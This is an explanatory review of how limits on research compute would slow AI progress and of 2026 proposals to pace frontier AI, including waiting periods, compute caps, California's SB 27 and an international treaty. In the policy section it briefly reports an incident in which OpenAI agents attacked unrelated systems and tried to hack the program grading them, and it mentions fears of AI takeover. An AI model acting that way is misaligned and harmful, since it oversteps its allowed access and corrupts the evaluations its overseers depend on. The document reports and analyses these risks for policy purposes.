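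If A grows too fast, A^β outpaces E^λ and growth slows down. If A grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction rise together, which is λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiments each take a steady share of all research compute, the two results combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of about 0.89, so if compute grows 3.8-fold a year, time horizons should lengthen 3.3-fold a year.

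Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which could only happen if γ didn't change. The algebra doesn't require γ to stay the same as models improve, so to forecast beyond 2025 they have to assume that it will.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred horizons for Qwen from benchmark scores.

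One shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation in 30 data points spanning a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the variation explained to 94.9 percent.

A curve that flattens at the top fits slightly better still, at 97.2 percent. Slower compute growth is forecast to delay a one-week time horizon by two years with the straight line and seven with the curve. Data from two model families isn't enough to tell which is right, and both families date from 2024, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason.

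### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep rising at its historical rate, and that after 2030 total compute would keep growing at the rate projected for the final year. Under these assumptions, compute grows at its historical pace until about 2028, then more slowly.

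AI then reaches a time horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must happen after the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was due one year into the slowdown arrives two years late, and one that was due three years in arrives six years late.

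Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario illustrative, and its starting point is already out of date because OpenAI's budget and the rate at which models improve have both changed since 2025.

### Three cuts

In the first case, a cut halves the growth rate of compute, and the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete rises from seven months to fourteen. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes about 4.4 doublings, which is 31 months at the old rate and 61 at the new one.

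A freeze on spending would slow progress more. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, total computing power would grow at about a fifth of its former rate, and time horizons would double roughly every three years. Going from a time horizon of a day to one of a month would then take about 13 years.

Next, suppose that a laboratory keeps its chips but gets no more, so that E and C are both frozen. With E constant, the second equation has an exact solution:

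A^β = (A^β at the freeze) × (1 + β × g × t)

Here g is the growth rate of A when the freeze begins, and t is the number of years since then. A^β grows linearly, so algorithms improve indefinitely, but by a smaller percentage each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.9 to 37), which makes g about 1.27. If β is 1, algorithms become 2.3 times as efficient in the first year of the freeze and 7.3 times as efficient after five years. Without the freeze, the five-year gain would have been more than 500-fold.

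In the third cut, experiments stop altogether, so E and dA/dt are both zero and algorithms stop improving at once. If C kept growing, larger training runs could still double time horizons about every 14 months, because algorithms supply just under half of the growth in the model. If C is frozen as well, time horizons stop lengthening.

| Cut | Time horizon after one year (multiple of the start) | After two years | After five years |
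|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 11 | 380 |
| Compute growth halves | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Compute frozen (β = 1) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| No experiments, training compute frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, a laboratory needs about ten years to make the gain that used to take one. That figure depends heavily on β, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate only the ratio λ/β. If β were 0.5, the same gain would take about four years. The freeze could also slow progress more than the row shows if many good ideas only help at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

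The last row is too strict. Nine of the innovations on Barnett's list took almost no FLOP to develop, so researchers without any experimental compute would still find some innovations.

### Does compute limit research, or labour?

Whitfill and colleagues left people out of the second equation because compute may be the main bottleneck and because doing so simplifies the algebra. This choice also rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. If this began, the model would no longer apply.

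They also tried a version that gives human labour about two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because compute has grown much faster than OpenAI's staff, and because labour doesn't increase C, which still needs chips. If compute stopped growing while staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, this version implies that time horizons would eventually double about every five years.

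Whether labour can replace compute depends on how the two combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute halves, labour has to rise by 76 percent to keep progress at the same speed, or by 41 percent with Whitfill and colleagues' weights. With either set of weights, a laboratory that lost half its experimental chips could make up for the loss if AI doubled each researcher's output.

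But this equation assumes that a laboratory can always trade one input for the other. If every idea needs a certain number of chip-hours to test, more researchers will only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviews an attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure the trade-off using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories could give teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or simply ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

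### AI researchers in place of chips

AI already does part of the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. METR (2026) notes that both reports advise great caution about such numbers. In an Anthropic survey, only four of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software.

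Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the result.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether such help could sustain itself, so that progress speeds up even if people and chips stay fixed. Better algorithms produce better models, and better models help find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if this product is greater than 1:

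return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

The first term is how fast algorithms have improved relative to the growth in research effort. The third comes from scaling studies, which imply that making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The second term, how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, is the least certain. With the other two at their estimated values, it would have to be at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, it has been around 9 percent by what the paper calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, though it has been rising.

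Nine-fifteenths is 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms therefore makes models useful enough to produce a further 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 percent. With feedback of this strength, AI research multiplies the effect of new chips and new staff, but it can't replace their growth forever.

This feedback would still soften a freeze considerably. Adding it to the freeze equation has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.4, so the gain that took ten years under frozen compute would take a little under four. This assumes that AI researchers remain as useful without additional chips for their experiments, which nobody has measured.

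AI systems that do research also need chips. A laboratory with a fixed supply has to divide it between running these systems, testing their ideas, training models and serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI for research.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one step needs by 90%. The whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that step can't raise the gain above 2. Progress would surge and then stall until somebody improved the other step. AI is likely to help most where researchers can check results quickly, such as in reducing the computing power needed to run a model. It is likely to help less with new model designs, which researchers can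 judge only after tests that use a lot of computing power.

### Faster progress in 2025 and 2026

Whitfill and colleagues assumed steady growth, which had begun to look doubtful even for the period they covered. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, finds that horizons had begun doubling about every 3.5 months, although compute was growing no faster than before. After two years at that pace, horizons would be about ten times longer than under the old trend. The commentary attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which improved models a great deal while using a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures, based on programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none.

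AI progress can be proportional to growth in computing power when averaged over many years, but that average is a poor guide to a period in which somebody finds a new use for existing chips.

The best evidence on the most recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

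METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

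Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, because it could help other developers. METR also found that AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

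Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks compute deserves more of the credit. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to double its research compute. Greenblatt's equation then divides the credit 55 to 45 between labour and compute. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. But extra chips were scarce and expensive in 2026, so Anthropic may not have expanded its experiments as much as the argument requires.

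Another explanation attributes hardly any of the acceleration to AI researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that progress in OpenAI's models accelerated roughly twofold in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, while progress in Anthropic's models did not. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it may have come from adopting the same technique. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025, but not its view of what has happened since.

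### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

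Pretraining loss is a narrow measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that models as a whole are improving seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

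Mowshowitz reads the data as showing that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this stall explains the jump that followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. When it solved its problems with large training runs in early 2026, it could apply two years of ideas and a stock of extra compute within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described that spring's model as two years of research coming to fruition.

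People who study AI policy call such a stock of unused chips or ideas an overhang. gw argues that others should have to rule out this explanation before they credit AI researchers, but doesn't claim that it is certainly true. The explanation suggests that much of the progress lost to a funding cut could be recovered if funding returned. OpenAI's progress in pretraining had almost stopped by this measure, but much of the lost ground came back once large runs resumed.

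### A cut in 2023 and a cut now

In 2023, people did nearly all the research, and investors paid for nearly all the chips. A cut to outside funding would have taken away both future compute and future researchers. By late 2026, the leading laboratories have far more chips, AI that can do part of the work, and, in Anthropic's case, revenue that exceeds the compute bill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats revenue as another feedback loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys more compute. That loop continues if investors withdraw but breaks if selling chips to the laboratory is banned.

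The table compares a freeze on all of a laboratory's compute under two sets of assumptions. The 2023 rows use Whitfill and colleagues' figures with β at 1 and no AI researchers. The 2026 rows include the feedback of 0.6 and an assumed rate of algorithmic improvement of tenfold a year at the start of the freeze, the highest estimate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites for the whole training process.

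| Date and policy | Time horizon after one year (multiple of the start) | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, no freeze | 3.3 | 11 |
| 2023, compute frozen | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2026, no freeze | 5.2 | 27 |
| 2026, compute frozen | 2.1 | 3.3 |

On these assumptions, a laboratory frozen in 2026 would start from much better models than one frozen in 2023 and would make more progress. But it would also fall further short of where it would have been without the freeze. After two years, its time horizon would be about an eighth of what it would otherwise have reached, compared with about a sixth for the laboratory frozen in 2023.

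The 2026 rows are less reliable than the 2023 rows. If nostalgebraist is right, the feedback is weaker than 0.6, and a frozen laboratory would slow almost as sharply as in 2023. If Tadepalli is right, much of the recent speed came from running more experiments, which a freeze on research compute would limit. A cut to salaries alone would probably matter less now than in 2023, because AI can write most of the code. A cut to chips would limit both the AI systems doing research and their experiments.

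## Limits on research computing proposed or adopted in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. Most of the proposals that followed leave AI companies their money and chips but restrict how they may use the chips. Lifland and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published many of these proposals and most of the estimates of how long they would delay AI development.

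Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

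Campaigners called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a five-part law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. To limit the speed, the law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend that period.

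*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind this. AI companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips, so a ban on all AI help would forbid a lot of routine work. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei wanted a clear rule between these extremes.

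### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. In the meantime, it moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related work to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

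Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed unworried, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The company had raised $81 billion in its first public share sale 11 days earlier. That sum alone would pay for about two years of compute at its recent rate of spending, so money was hardly a constraint when Anthropic slowed down.

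Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, Gangwar reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). The company calls the wait an experiment.

A law would need a more exact rule. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers wait before using each copy of a model they save during training, for ten days at first and perhaps 90 later. The wait would begin when an auditor received the copy's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights, which would prevent the developer from later substituting a different model. Until the wait ended, the developer could test the copy for safety and continue training it, but not use it for other work inside the company.

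annawang decided against also stopping training during the wait. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer copies for testing, and they would build up a stock of unused ideas to apply when training resumed. The auditor could release a particular model early in an emergency, for example to help stop another model that was already causing damage.

### Moving compute from research to customers

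Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). The company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how long, with which model and data, and whether the results fed into training.

The company next converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and classifies the jobs. Capabilities research includes training better models, experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, and running AI systems that help with any of these. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. The company then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

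A regulator, or the companies themselves, could then cap research computing. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. The company keeps all its chips and may earn more for a while if demand for its existing models is high enough.

Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the difficult part. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define it crisply and that many cases are borderline. A laboratory might describe an experiment on training methods as safety work, or train its next model on answers it had produced for customers. Larsen and Dean would count the second as capabilities research, but an auditor would have to notice it.

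In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a way to limit research computing without judging every experiment. A company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it had to publish, with limited exceptions. The company could still pass off capabilities research as safety research, but its competitors would then be able to read about it, which would remove much of the incentive to cheat. However, any useful discovery in the published work would also spread quickly to other AI developers.

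### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of all these measures. The table gives its figures for Anthropic's two steps, Amodei's proposed waiting period, and a 15 percent cap on capabilities research.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
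| 14-day wait | In force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
| 15 percent cap | Starts in January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself ever faster |

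The first three rows are medians of very wide ranges, and Larsen and Dean call the estimate for the cap rough.

Anthropic's training delay has little effect because it postpones one training run while other research continues. By January, researchers will have found better methods that the new model can use from the start. Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead over competitors, which matters to the company, but by this estimate dangerous AI is delayed by only about a twentieth of that time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

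A waiting period applies to each new model, so AI systems doing research are always somewhat out of date. This lag matters more when models improve faster. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, they gain about 9 percent in 14 days, and a researcher with a two-week-old model loses little. If that tenfold gain took only a month, they would become almost three times as efficient in those 14 days. This is why the estimated delays grow after AI has taken over the research.

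A cap on research compute takes effect immediately. A laboratory that was using 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research would lose more than three-quarters of that compute under a 15 percent cap. The same staff would then make progress about half as fast, according to Greenblatt's equation for the speed of research. The cap would also limit the AI systems that might replace the lost experiments, because running them for research counts towards the 15 percent.

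But the laboratory's total compute keeps growing. If it quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute bill has, 15 percent of the new total equals the old research budget after a little over a year. Research compute then grows as it would have without the cap, but about a year later, which agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate. If the financing squeeze slowed growth to a doubling each year, the delay would be about two years. A research cap and a shortage of money would therefore reinforce each other.

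The cap wouldn't halt frontier AI by itself. Fifteen percent of Anthropic's compute would still cost about $1.5 billion a quarter. That would be enough for a training run larger than Grok 4's but not much else, and easily enough for experiments like the ones Barnett catalogued.

All the estimates in the table come from one group, and several use the same model of how AI takes over its own development. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Members of the group expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027, and one member's median estimate is as early as May. If AI systems contribute less to research than the group expects, waiting periods would achieve less, because they restrict only the work that AI does. A compute cap would still restrict human researchers' experiments.

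### California's SB 27

On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which contains both a compute cap and a waiting period. Both would apply from 1 April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage of the cap or the length of the wait.

It covers "very large" developers, which have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on research and development for such models. That spending includes staff as well as compute. Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute alone in about ten days. The research budgets Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai were far below the $1 billion threshold.

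These developers could use only a set share of their compute for frontier research, including experiments, training and running AI agents. They would also have to wait after a new model's weights last changed before using the model to automate this research. Meanwhile, they could sell access to the model, evaluate it, train it further or use it for safety and security.

The companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their compute use. The California Office of Emergency Services could limit research compute and require that a minimum share go to reducing risks, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

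Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill, and the AI Futures Project advised one of its sponsors, but they list several ways around it. The most serious is that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt. A training run of that size costs about $22 million at the chip prices used earlier, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which came within three points of Grok 4, took less than half that much compute. As methods improve, a company could do more and more of its research with small, newly trained models that are exempt. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

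A developer could also choose the method of counting operations that gives its research the lowest total, or leave research to a start-up that the bill doesn't cover and then acquire the results. Independent verification of the reports would begin in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The penalties are court orders and fines of up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. Depending on that percentage, a very rich company might find the fines cheaper than complying.

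The bill is still a proposal. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January. The bill would therefore have to pass unusually quickly to meet the April date. Congress might also override it. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it yet.

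SB 27 has supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies it would restrict, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), although the commentator Roon doubts that limiting a percentage of compute is a good method. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but wouldn't have endorsed a similar one a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Another bill, SB 11, would go further by imposing a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the same day's package.

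### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting a property of the models instead. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One of the measurements would be perplexity, which comes directly from the loss in predicting text:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum.

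*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses four difficulties that Pachocki named with this idea. Perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. A given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. And models can improve through post-training while their pretraining loss stays the same, as the wide gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3 shows.

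Larsen and colleagues think a shared test text could make companies' figures comparable. But they find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn them into excellent AI researchers. Those systems could then find ways to build more capable models despite the limit.

A company could also deliberately make its model's perplexity look worse. For example, it could train the model to give every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would then make the model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as a change in how the model divides text into tokens.

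A perplexity limit would also create an overhang. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues reply that compute caps and waiting periods have similar drawbacks, since a company can switch its chips back to research or start using its newest models when a restriction ends. The overhang makes the limit harmful overall only if the later surge outweighs the time gained. Larsen and colleagues support the limit, but prefer other measures or a version that also restricts pretraining research.

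### Rivals abroad, delayed benefits and protected leaders

Many people object that American limits would let China take the lead. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and fewer good algorithms to steal. That is probably true to some extent, given how much followers save through distillation. But Chinese models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's measure, so a cap that delayed American companies by a year could erase the lead unless Chinese progress also slowed by several months.

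Amodei's answer is to keep the chip controls in place while trying to cooperate with Beijing on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument seems convincing for a delay of weeks or a few months, but much less so for one of several years. The AI Futures Project itself thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China.

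Any slowdown also delays the benefits of better models. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and describes losing a parent to an illness that became curable only a few years later. For a patient in that parent's position, a year's delay could be fatal. Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast, and that building AI recklessly could do great damage. Compute caps have the added advantage of freeing chips to run existing models. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the compute serving customers rises to 2.7 times its previous level, so hospitals and laboratories could use current AI more while waiting for better models.

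In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the people asking for the limits. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. In reply to a similar complaint about the California bills, Mowshowitz argues that they restrict only the frontier laboratories and so put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

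That reply works for small competitors, which SB 27 exempts, but a large newcomer would have more reason to complain. If it spent over $1 billion on research but had few customers, a 15 percent cap could leave most of its chips idle, while Anthropic could sell the use of its remaining 85 percent. A percentage cap also lets the company with the most chips do the most research. It could therefore protect the present leaders from each other and from rich challengers, even if they didn't design it to do so.

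### A slower pace or a pause

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely if they take enough care. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to work out within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A pause would gain some time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown.

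The two sides disagree mainly about how much safety work remains. If it needs only an extra year or two, waiting periods and compute caps might provide much of that time, and a pause would do more harm than good. If it needs a decade, none of the measures in the table would provide nearly enough time. Larsen and Dean, discussing their own cap, say a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

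They also disagree about what is feasible. Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could order American companies to pause with almost no preparation. The simplest version would require the companies to use all their compute for serving customers, so auditors wouldn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research. In that respect, a pause is easier to enforce than a 15 percent cap. But the order would apply only to American companies, and Amodei's objection is largely about developers elsewhere. If negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

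## Proposed international agreements to halt frontier development

American limits don't bind developers in other countries, so a worldwide halt would need an agreement between governments. Two groups have proposed detailed agreements that start with the United States and China. Both accept that the methods for building a language model are already public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could kill everyone, proposes stopping large training runs and most research on better methods, for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project proposes letting development continue more slowly under joint supervision, with the research made public.

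Both groups want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, until researchers know how to make it safe.

### MIRI's limits on training and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and the reasons for each article. The AI Futures Project calls a worldwide moratorium of this kind Plan S, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*.

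The draft sorts training runs by size. The last column gives the cost of a run at the upper limit, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent of peak speed.

| Training run | Rule | Cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | $22,500 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | $2.25 million |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | $225,000 |

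Scher and colleagues chose to limit training compute because inspectors can measure it. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit slightly below the compute used to train good models from mid-2025, so that methods could improve somewhat before a model trained within the limit became dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the permitted compute, and Grok 4 took about 500 times. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

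The limit on further training exists because governments can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded, but can stop developers from using a lot of compute to improve them. The limit may be too high. If the chips ran at 25 percent of peak speed, the final training run for DeepSeek's R1 took less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP, well within the limit. Inspectors could still have refused it, because runs of that size may use only methods on an approved list.

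The chip rules would apply to any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. At high speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model but would find a banned run impractically slow. A lower limit would be safer, but inspectors would have more trouble finding the smaller clusters it covered.

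Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the reported jobs. They could also make operators connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so this would allow a company to serve customers but not to train new models. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

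### Why MIRI would restrict research too

Limits on chips and training get weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cluster limit just as quickly:

limit after t years = 16 H100s ÷ (yearly improvement)^t

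The table also shows a slower rate, 1.9 times a year, which Forethought calculated for small models with fixed compute.

| Years after the treaty starts | Limit if methods improve 3 times a year | Limit if methods improve 1.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

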